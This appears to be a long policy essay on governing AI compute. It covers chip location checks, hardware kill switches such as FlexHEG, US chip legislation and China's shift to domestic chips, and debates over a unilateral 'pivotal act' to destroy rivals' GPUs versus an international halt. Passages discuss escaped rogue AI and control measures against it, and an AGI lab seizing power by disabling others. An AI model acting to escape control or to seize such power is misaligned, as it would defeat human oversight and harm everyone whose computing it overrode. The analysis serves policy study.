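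A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so the practical way to cheat is to copy the chip's identity to another device near the server. That requires getting a secret key out of the chip, which stronger physical protection would make harder.

Researchers have already demonstrated location verification on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

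A location check only produces a report. It becomes a switch if the chip slows or stops when it can't confirm that it is somewhere permitted. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the servers used for the check could then shut down a chosen chip by not answering it, even if the chip had never moved. To prevent this, they suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers, or letting chips rely on servers that belong to several states.

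### Fixed rules and discretion

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would check what the chip is doing as well as whether it has permission. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This *guarantee processor* could, for example, count the operations used to train a model. It would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, and the next processor would add its own count. If the total reached an agreed limit, the processors would block further training.

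The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the chip's owner. If its sensors detect an attempt to break in, it erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely to destroy chips that weren't under physical attack.

FlexHEG's designers distinguish fixed rules from discretionary enforcement. A fixed rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, would usually apply to every chip, so whoever sets it can't easily single out one company. An operating license is discretionary because the issuer can renew one owner's and refuse another's. Petrie and colleagues see uses for both, since an issuer can refuse a license over misconduct that the chip can't detect. They acknowledge that a license for general use would amount to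 a remote off-switch.

Some fixed rules would help against rogue AI while giving nobody much power over a rival. For example, the guarantee processors could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, making a copy that escaped to ordinary machines useless. The encryption would have to be in place before the escape, and it would do nothing about models trained on other hardware. FlexHEG also couldn't identify a rogue system by its purpose. The FlexHEG proposal gives the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same to the chip whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

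A general rule can still be aimed at one company. If only one developer is about to exceed a certain amount of training compute, a new limit just below that amount would stop it without affecting its competitors. It therefore matters who can change the rules, and the designs allow that power to be held by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could restrict what future updates contain, so an update might replace a fixed rule with a license requirement.

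They suggest a baseline of permitted uses, which they compare to a "bill of rights". If a chip's license or rules expired, it could still do certain kinds of work, such as running in small clusters or running models that authorities had already approved. A hospital could keep using its diagnostic model, while a developer could no longer train a new one. But nobody could reliably force owners to accept corrections to the baseline, so any loophole might be permanent.

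FlexHEG is further from production than a simple license. An existing prototype uses detailed measurements of power consumption. Manufacturers already sell small security processors in tamper-responsive cases, but an AI chip gives off far more heat and has to fit into a crowded server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that when one chip has to both run the AI and check it, improving security can delay the whole product. Petrie and Aarne hope to avoid some of that delay by adding separate hardware to existing chips, although an attacker might be able to disconnect it more easily.

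### How long switches would take to spread

Switches built into new chips matter only once enough people own those chips. Suppose that the installed stock of AI compute doubles every year, that nobody retires old chips and that every new chip has a switch. The new chips then make up half the stock after one year, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three. If the stock doubles every *d* months, their share after *m* months is 1 − 2^(−*m*/*d*).

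Compute has been growing faster than that. Petrie cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. In January 2026 Epoch put the doubling time for AI chips from all the main designers at about seven months.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (assumed) | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
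| 10 months (Nvidia chips) | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 7 months (all main designers) | 70% | 91% | 97% |

On the seven-month estimate, chips without switches would make up 3 percent of the total after three years. But they would still provide as much compute as all the AI chips in the world did when the first chip with a switch went on sale. An escaped AI could run on any of them. They would be much less useful to a rival developer, whose competitors would have more than 30 times as much compute on newer chips. Switches would therefore give whoever controls them power over leading developers well before they could contain an escaped AI.

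The three years start when the new chips go on sale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. A firmware license could spread sooner because it might work on chips already in use.

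### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, and the US government had recently agreed to let it resume sales. The regulator claimed American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

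Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied on August 5 that the company's chips had backdoors or kill switches. He wrote that they shouldn't have them, because a deliberate weakness would help hackers.

The regulator could cite proposals by American politicians. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In July, the White House told the government in its AI Action Plan to explore the same idea. Neither was evidence that Nvidia had built a kill switch. China also had a commercial reason to raise concerns, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

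The buyers' fear could be reasonable even if Nvidia's denial is true. A customer can't fully inspect a proprietary chip. And if Petrie and Aarne are right that new firmware could add a license requirement, a chip with no kill switch today could get one later. A customer could refuse the update, but would then miss its security fixes.

The episode supports Ansari's judgment that the main objection to remote disablement is "political, not technical". He argues that it would concentrate power over critical infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, and that many importing countries would find this unacceptable. By contrast, he notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't switch them off. He rates remote disablement as politically speculative and says it still needs technical research.

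### The Chip Security Act at the end of 2026

The version of the Chip Security Act now close to becoming law deals with finding chips and doesn't appear to require a way to shut them down. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Accounts differ on what it requires. The committee's announcement quotes the chairman of the House's China committee as saying that the bill would implement location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the Foreign Affairs Committee had chosen lighter regulation, which wouldn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown and would accept some existing security practices instead.

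The government would need to spend only about $12 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Chip makers would do most of the work, and would also have to report credible signs that someone had diverted their products. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. That study could recommend off-switches, though these accounts mention no requirement that it do so.

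By November the Senate had added the bill and two others aimed at China to its version of the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had offered comments but no endorsement, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation, then gave all three bills new momentum.

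In early December, the last senator who needed to approve the bills agreed to include them in the final defense package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "or" might let a company comply by keeping good records of its chips, even if the chips don't report their own location. Both houses still had to pass the package, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

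Nvidia had already taken a step toward tracking its chips, which an industry group that includes the company had earlier called untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30 it announced a new requirement for its specialist cloud customers outside the United States, who would have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence. When the US government audits them, the program can show where their processors are. This is far from a kill switch, but foreign buyers will know that Washington can use location reports to decide who gets the next shipment.

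### China's move to its own chips

A switch gives its holder no power over chips made by someone else, and China has been steering its companies away from American ones. In August 2025 officials discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20. In September the internet regulator told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China, according to the *Financial Times*. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

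The policy has allowed some sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and some sales went ahead despite resistance from Chinese customs. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. But the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

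It is uncertain how well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release three more generations of its Ascend AI chips by the end of 2028. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that Chinese designs are approaching recent Western ones. China also lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, which matters more for producing millions of chips than for designing a good one.

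Replacing even some foreign chips with domestic ones would weaken a foreign switch. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and half of the added compute comes from domestic chips without the switch. After three years, the foreign switch would cover about 44 percent of the country's compute instead of 87.5 percent. A threat to that share would still be serious, but the country could keep its most important work on the rest. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own development, and fear of a kill switch could plausibly have the same effect.

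Washington's plans also conflict. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defense package, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. A ban may slow Chinese developers now, but the United States can't later switch off chips it never sold. To get a remote switch over China's AI, the United States would first have to let China buy the chips, then hope China came to depend on them.

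### Disabling the machines that make chips

The nearest reported precedent for a remote chip switch is the ability to shut down chipmaking machines in Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced machines there if China invaded. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials about this ability. Both companies declined to comment, so the claim rests on anonymous sources, and no public test has shown how well the shutdown would work.

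If the report is right, the switch would mainly keep an invader from using captured machines. That would serve TSMC, their rightful owner, whereas a switch in an AI chip could be used against the chip's owner. But an invader who expected the factories to stop working would have less reason to want them, so the switch might influence a rival even if no one used it.

Remote locks have already been used on simpler machines. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. They were reportedly looking for a way around the lock, and CNN's source thought they could make money from the spare parts even if they didn't find one. A locked AI chip would be harder to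 sell for parts, since most of its value lies in a single piece of silicon.

Chipmaking machines also need regular maintenance from their makers. The Match Act, the third bill in the defense package, would limit the equipment that ASML and other foreign companies can sell to China. An earlier version would also have barred them from servicing certain machines already there. According to Eastland, the current version would allow that servicing with US permission. Refusing permission could gradually reduce the output of the factories that China needs to replace American chips.

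## Destroying every rival's chips: the "burn all GPUs" proposal

Refusing licenses, repairs or sales weakens a rival slowly and leaves it with some working chips. A far more extreme idea is for one group with a very capable AI system to destroy everyone else's chips and then stop anyone from making more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized this idea as "burn all GPUs". He has said he doesn't advocate it, although he thought the first group with such a system would have to do something almost as drastic. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should stop everyone by agreement instead.

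### What Yudkowsky meant

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans at every kind of mental work, and *superintelligence* is AI that is much better than humans at all of it. *Alignment* is the problem of making such systems do what people want.

A *pivotal act* is an action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's glossary, the act must still make a large difference a billion years later. Curing cancer would not qualify, because it wouldn't change whether a superintelligence later killed the patients. The term also covered catastrophes until November 2021, when a colleague narrowed it with Yudkowsky's consent.

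In the same month, MIRI published a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's position, whoever builds AGI first must align it to some extent, avoid making it stronger than their alignment methods can handle, and perform a pivotal act that keeps others from building AGI that strong.

In the public discussion around that time, somebody suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. He wrote that a swarm of nanomachines (microscopic robots) would count if it melted every large GPU cluster and prevented anyone from linking even two GPUs again. He agreed that this was unrealistic and said he used it for that reason, since any real pivotal act would shock people and he could at least tell them why nobody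 would do this one. He also said he could see an easier pivotal act, but he didn't name it.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) repeats the example as "burn all GPUs" and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop others from destroying the world. He adds that if it were not an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the minimal pivotal act "and hence correct answer", and he couldn't disown it. His denial therefore covers only this particular act, which he rejects because it would be needlessly hard to do safely. He still thinks the first group with AGI must stop the others by force.

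He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a method would still keep an AI system safe if the system were strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks most methods fail because they either produce a system too weak to do this or don't make a strong one safe.

A pivotal act need not target chips. One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) preferred using AGI to build fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who might then solve the problem. The usual objection is that anyone able to run a human mind on a computer would already have superhuman AI.

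### Which premises carry the weight

The argument for destroying rivals' chips goes roughly like this:

1. Soon after one group can build AGI, several others will be able to as well.
2. At least one of them will build it carelessly.
3. A single careless system could kill everyone, and nobody else could stop it.
4. Persuasion, law and diplomacy will not stop all of these groups in time.
5. The first group will have a system that it can control and that is strong enough to stop the others.
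6. So the first group should use its system to stop them.

The claim that others will catch up is fairly plausible. Yudkowsky estimates that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in a MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

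If enough groups catch up, carelessness by at least one of them becomes likely even when each is fairly careful. Suppose that each group has a 90 percent chance of being careful enough. The chance that all six are careful is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. With 20 groups it falls to 12 percent. (This treats the groups as independent, but a common regulator or a shared scare could make all of them more careful at once.)

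The claim that one careless system could kill everyone is much easier to dispute. A reader of Andrew Critch's essay on pivotal acts, discussed below, asked why a safe AI system in the lead couldn't protect people without attacking anyone, for example by developing vaccines quickly, deterring attacks, or helping the groups compromise. The reader later conceded that the careful group might spend so much on safety that a less careful one overtook it. If defense is feasible, though, the leader doesn't need to destroy its rivals' chips.

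Most of the disagreement is about whether governments can be persuaded to stop careless developers. Someone who thinks they can has no reason to want a private group to do it by force. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would act. He wrote in 2022 that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline, because weaker groups would become able to build AGI as chips and algorithms improved. He thought only a complete halt to progress in both, everywhere on Earth, would remove it.

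Yudkowsky himself expects the premise about control to fail. *AGI Ruin* is mostly a list of reasons why nobody is on course to align a system that strong. He also argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that a system weak enough to be safe could do and that would still stop everyone else. The other developers are about as capable as the first group and don't want to be stopped. A system that can defeat all of them could presumably defeat its own makers too, so its makers would need to solve alignment before using it. On his own view, the argument shows how much power it would take to stop the other developers, but it isn't a plan that anyone can carry out.

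### Why burning the chips once would not be enough

Burning every AI chip in the world would delay AI surprisingly little if the chip factories kept working. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips doubles every seven months, so factories would need only that long to replace it. The table counts the stock on the day of the fire as 1 and assumes that production continues on the same path afterward and that nobody retires old chips.

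| Months after the fire | Stock if nothing had happened | Stock after the fire | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | everything |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 months |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | about 3 months |
| 28 | 16 | 15 | about 3 weeks |

The actual delay would be longer, because chip factories depend on computers and their customers would have lost a lot of money. But after two or three years, the loss of the burned chips would hardly matter.

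Destroying the factories as well would give researchers more time. The reader who defended the nuclear option thought it might gain them ten years, 5 to 20 times as long as they would have if disaster were otherwise six months to two years away. Yudkowsky answered that algorithms would improve in the meantime, until even the old GPUs were enough to build AGI. Research would continue more slowly without new chips, and if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years.

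People would also look for substitutes. Other readers pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, though less efficiently, and that developers can spread a job over many small computers. Chip designers could study how the nanomachines recognize a GPU and then disguise their next product. The destroyers would have to respond to each workaround, and would end up inspecting every kind of computer indefinitely.

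Yudkowsky described the result as a suspension of AGI development "pending an unlock". Someone would have to decide when to lift the suspension, and everyone else's computing would depend on that decision. He also noted that a group with nanomachines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things almost as easily, or threaten to. The group could then compel any government on almost any subject. One reader concluded that every real pivotal act would require the AI team to become a world government.

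Probably no one could get that far in secret. Nobody has built nanomachines like these, and a skeptic with experience in hardware argued that thinking of a design is less than 1 percent of the work of making something function. Even a brilliant AI system would have to order parts, build a factory, and test and repair its machines, which could take years and would alert its rivals. A cyberattack would need fewer parts, but the best-known precedent, the Stuxnet worm, destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at its target in Iran. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was built for one kind of equipment at a known site. An attack on all AI chips would have to work against many kinds of machines, including spares switched off in a warehouse.

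Defenders reply that a system able to do the first part could also do the rest. That may be true of a superintelligence, but the proposal then depends even more on the premise about control.

### Critch's case against planning it

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely intending to shut down all rivals does harm. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with AGI should shut down the others by force. He ​counts some nonviolent methods as "force", such as hacking competitors, wrecking their hardware, running media campaigns to get them closed, or threatening to do any of these.

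He expects a laboratory with this intention to have trouble with outsiders first, because other institutions will not want to work with it. It has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies' property, and as it grows they will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might take a copy of the AI and use it against the company for their own idea of the greater good. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

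The effect on rivals may be worse. The intention would leak as people changed jobs. Competing laboratories would then expect the winner to impose its own theory of safety on everyone, and they would fear for their property and even their physical safety. Each would have a reason to move faster and take more risks, increasing the carelessness the plan was meant to prevent.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some other project would probably cause it eventually if the world let all of them continue. But he denies that the first laboratory must therefore attack the rest. He argues that well before the laboratory has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential people who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help regulate everyone.

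He does think humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, perhaps with non-nuclear devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan it. His examples of an emergency are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". The second is a rival state, and whoever held the devices would presumably decide which states were irresponsible.

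### The replies

Several readers thought that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. As one put it, people who believe that the United Nations can be persuaded to act don't generally favor a unilateral pivotal act in the first place. Telling the others that "humanity" should build the emergency tools gives them nothing to do. Another reader dared him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. (In such research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, which can make it more dangerous.)

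On the website LessWrong, one reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that a unilateral act was still a far easier problem, even with the troubles Critch described. A reply said that other players react to the intention, and that this outweighs every other consideration. The reply is strong because rivals can start to react years before the laboratory has any means of attacking them.

Another reader asked what the successful team was supposed to do the day after, when every government on Earth would regard it as an enemy. Participants had raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2021, and one expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and put its AGI to other uses. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to solve it. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. A participant answered that bigger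 governments would be very tempted to take the AGI from a small one, which would also face great pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property.

The most practical objection may be that if states can arrest the team trying to disarm everyone, the first state to reach its building would probably get the weapon. If they can't, nobody can hold the team to its promises.

Senator Kennedy's bill and California's plans partly support Critch's alternative. Both followed the Hugging Face break-in, a demonstration of danger that prompted officials who had no part in building the technology to act. But neither proposal is law yet, and neither would stop development worldwide.

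### Aiming at institutions instead

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions, none of which would control all of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of pulse emitters would physically disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. One body might design the emitters, while different states installed them in their own territory. The change would happen piece by piece and would frighten people less than a laboratory's plan to transform the world by itself.

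Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters and the violence it would use against countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that Critch's version might sound milder only because it was vaguer.

Part of this criticism is unfair. If many states each control the emitters on their own soil, no single state can disable the whole world's computers. But the question about refusal is a good one, because an emitter in the United States cannot stop an AI system in a country without emitters unless somebody attacks that country. False alarms are another danger. One reader compared the network to a system that launches a missile whenever software flags a possible rogue AI. Others worried that a program complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would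 also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

By 2025 MIRI itself was proposing to work through institutions. Scher and colleagues still aim to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but they would leave the chips intact and place duties on the governments, companies and researchers who use them. The law would forbid research that leads toward superintelligence, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip counts.

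### From a secret act to a public halt

Yudkowsky made his first widely read case for an agreed halt in an article that TIME published on March 29, 2023. He had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to end all large training runs everywhere, indefinitely, and to shut down large GPU clusters. Governments would track every GPU sold and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Governments and militaries would get no exceptions. China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

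Most of the attention went to his statement that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. In notes added over the next two days, he explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He did not propose using them first.

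He defended his frankness by arguing that every law ultimately rests on force. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, but granted that lawful force is not always right. He also thought the allies should announce in advance what they would attack, so that no country would build a cluster thinking they were bluffing.

Critics replied that nothing like this had accompanied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, pointed out that states had sometimes used force against proliferation but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without being bombed for it.

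Yudkowsky agreed that striking a country that had signed no treaty would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The precedent is a poor match because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not. The UN Security Council condemned the attack. Yudkowsky believes that without the attack, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack drove Iraq into a more determined, secret program.

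In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is its central claim, and The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the qualification that it applies to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its writers call an illustration because they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. In November MIRI published the longer proposal by Scher and colleagues, who admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

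That proposal limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run can use. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The cap is low enough that, by the proposal's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. People could keep using today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, consolidate them in monitored sites and track new ones. It would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that stayed outside, and disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

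One critic of the book thought no treaty could deal with a danger as great as the one the book describes. The critic thought that a world government with the power to ban AI might be able to, but that creating one was almost impossible.

### What changes when the disarming is mutual

An agreement changes who gains from reducing the total amount of compute. We can compare three ways of reducing it using the same developers A, B and C, which have 50, 30 and 20 units.

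| | A | B | C | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| A destroys its rivals' chips | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone gives up half | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50% |
| Nobody may use more than 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 33% |

If A destroys its rivals' chips, it holds all the compute that remains, so B and C have every reason to strike or hide their chips before A acts. If all three give up half their chips, nobody moves ahead. A common ceiling applies the same rule to all three but takes the most from A. The proposed limits on training resemble the ceiling, which is why Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. To accept such limits, Washington would have to believe that the danger was worse than losing that lead.

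An agreed halt also removes the reward for finishing first, if each side can check that the other has stopped. The 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares such a halt to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow verified that they were both giving up nuclear weapons. Abecassis, who co-wrote the proposal, likens the coalition to earlier alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

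Compliance would be hard to check because a forbidden training run could be small. An H100 working at half its top 8-bit speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden site with 758 of them, the threshold for the new American rule on remote access, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Such a run would not produce a model as good as today's best, but a series of them could help a cheater improve its methods.

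Keeping the chips intact instead of burning them lets hospitals and businesses continue to use them and lets the coalition lift the halt later. But a government that changed its mind could expel the inspectors, take back 100,000 H100s, and finish a run a hundred times larger than the cap in about 12 days at the same speed. The other members would have to respond within that time.

The moral difference is largest when the rule is applied to members, because each has agreed to it, knows it in advance and is subject to it. A laboratory that burned the world's GPUs would do so without asking anyone, and would harm many people, including some who had never tried to build AGI.

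The agreement changes much less for a country outside it. MIRI notes that the treaty would not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. An outsider that lost its data center to those measures would not have consented to them. The best justification is self-defense, since an outsider that builds a superintelligence would be risking the lives of people who hadn't consented to that either. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and many experts put the chance at around that level. If the true risk is tiny, the two leading AI powers would have disarmed everyone behind them for very little benefit.

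The halt could last for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs it. They could admit other states, but the proposal is designed so that only a few governments would need to agree to change the rules, and those governments would decide when anyone could start building again.

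## When the threat of a shutdown works, and how rivals respond

A state or company that can shut down a rival's compute may get what it wants just by threatening to. Suppose a cloud provider tells a developer to abandon a training run or lose its rented chips. The developer will weigh what it would lose by refusing against what it would lose by obeying.

### A simple model

The target should concede if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the holder of the power would carry out the cutoff, *D* is the damage from the cutoff after the target has found whatever substitutes it can, and *C* is what the target would lose by conceding.

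Suppose a cutoff would cause the target a loss of 100, but it could recover 60 by moving its work to other chips. Then *D* is 40. If the target thinks the holder is as likely as not to follow through, its expected loss from refusing is 20, so it will refuse if conceding means a loss of 30. To change its mind, the holder would have to raise *p* above 0.75 or *D* above 60. If conceding means a loss of 50, no threat of this size works, because the target would lose less by refusing even if the cutoff were certain.

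*C* could be enormous when the demand is to stop building advanced AI, because a government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest would be giving up its security if it agreed. The same government might accept a smaller demand, such as letting inspectors count the chips at one site.

A cutoff also hurts the holder. SpaceX, for example, would lose the money that Anthropic pays it for data center capacity. Once the target has refused, a rational holder will follow through only if it gains more than it loses. Following through might weaken a rival or show that the holder means what it says, but it might also reduce revenue or provoke retaliation. The target can only guess at these gains and losses, and *p* reflects that guess.

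Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that a threat also needs an assurance. Someone told to stop or be shot has to believe that stopping will save him. Let *q* be the chance that the holder cuts the target off even after it obeys. The target then concedes if (*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*. With *p* at 0.9, *q* at 0.1 and *D* still 40, the left side is 32, so a target with a *C* of 30 concedes. If *q* is 0.2, the left side falls to 28 and the target refuses.

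A serious problem for threats between AI rivals is that a rival with the power to shut down the target's compute may be glad to see the target weakened anyway. That makes its threat believable, but its promise to stop if the target complies is hard to believe. The target may reason that it will lose its compute whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it was asked to give up.

Schelling also thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. Someone who makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a deadline. A target that gives in to compellence also has to change course in public, whereas one deterred from starting a forbidden training run can claim it never meant to start.

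Two disputes from 2026 fit the model fairly well. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms even though the threat to declare it a supply-chain risk proved real, presumably because it saw conceding as a very large loss. Cursor had little to lose from OpenAI's cutoff, but apparently it didn't have to give up much to avoid it either.

### Chokepoints

*D* is largest when the target can get what it needs only through the holder. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks of money, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint" effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from a position in a network.

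To use a hub against rivals, a state needs both the hub on its territory and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor the world's financial messages and exclude banks from the system. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. It is building both powers over compute. Nvidia's tracking software and the Commerce Department's questions about who rents chips give it information, and the new rule on remote access lets it shut others out.

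In the *Foreign Affairs* article "How to Fight an Economic War", Fishman (2026) sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market. The target must be unable to find substitutes quickly. And the holder must be able to do far more harm than it suffers.

AI chips pass the first test easily, since Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the market above 85 percent. They pass the second for now, though China is trying to change that by moving to its own chips. Cloud computing is a weaker case. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold over 70 percent of the market, but a customer of one can often move to another unless Washington gives all four the same order. Hosted models mostly fail the second test. Fishman gives medical masks as an example of a false chokepoint. China supplied about three quarters of American mask imports in January 2020,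 but American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak.

Fishman warns that the best use of a chokepoint depends on the goal. To deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the cutoff in reserve. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off now, but then it can't threaten to withhold the same chips later.

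### What the record of economic sanctions shows

Economic sanctions provide the longest record of similar threats. In the best-known data set, Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues grade each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two grades and count 9 or more as a success. In their 1990 edition, they counted 40 successes in 115 episodes. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), Hufbauer reported success in a third of 224 episodes, while admitting to "tolerant standards".

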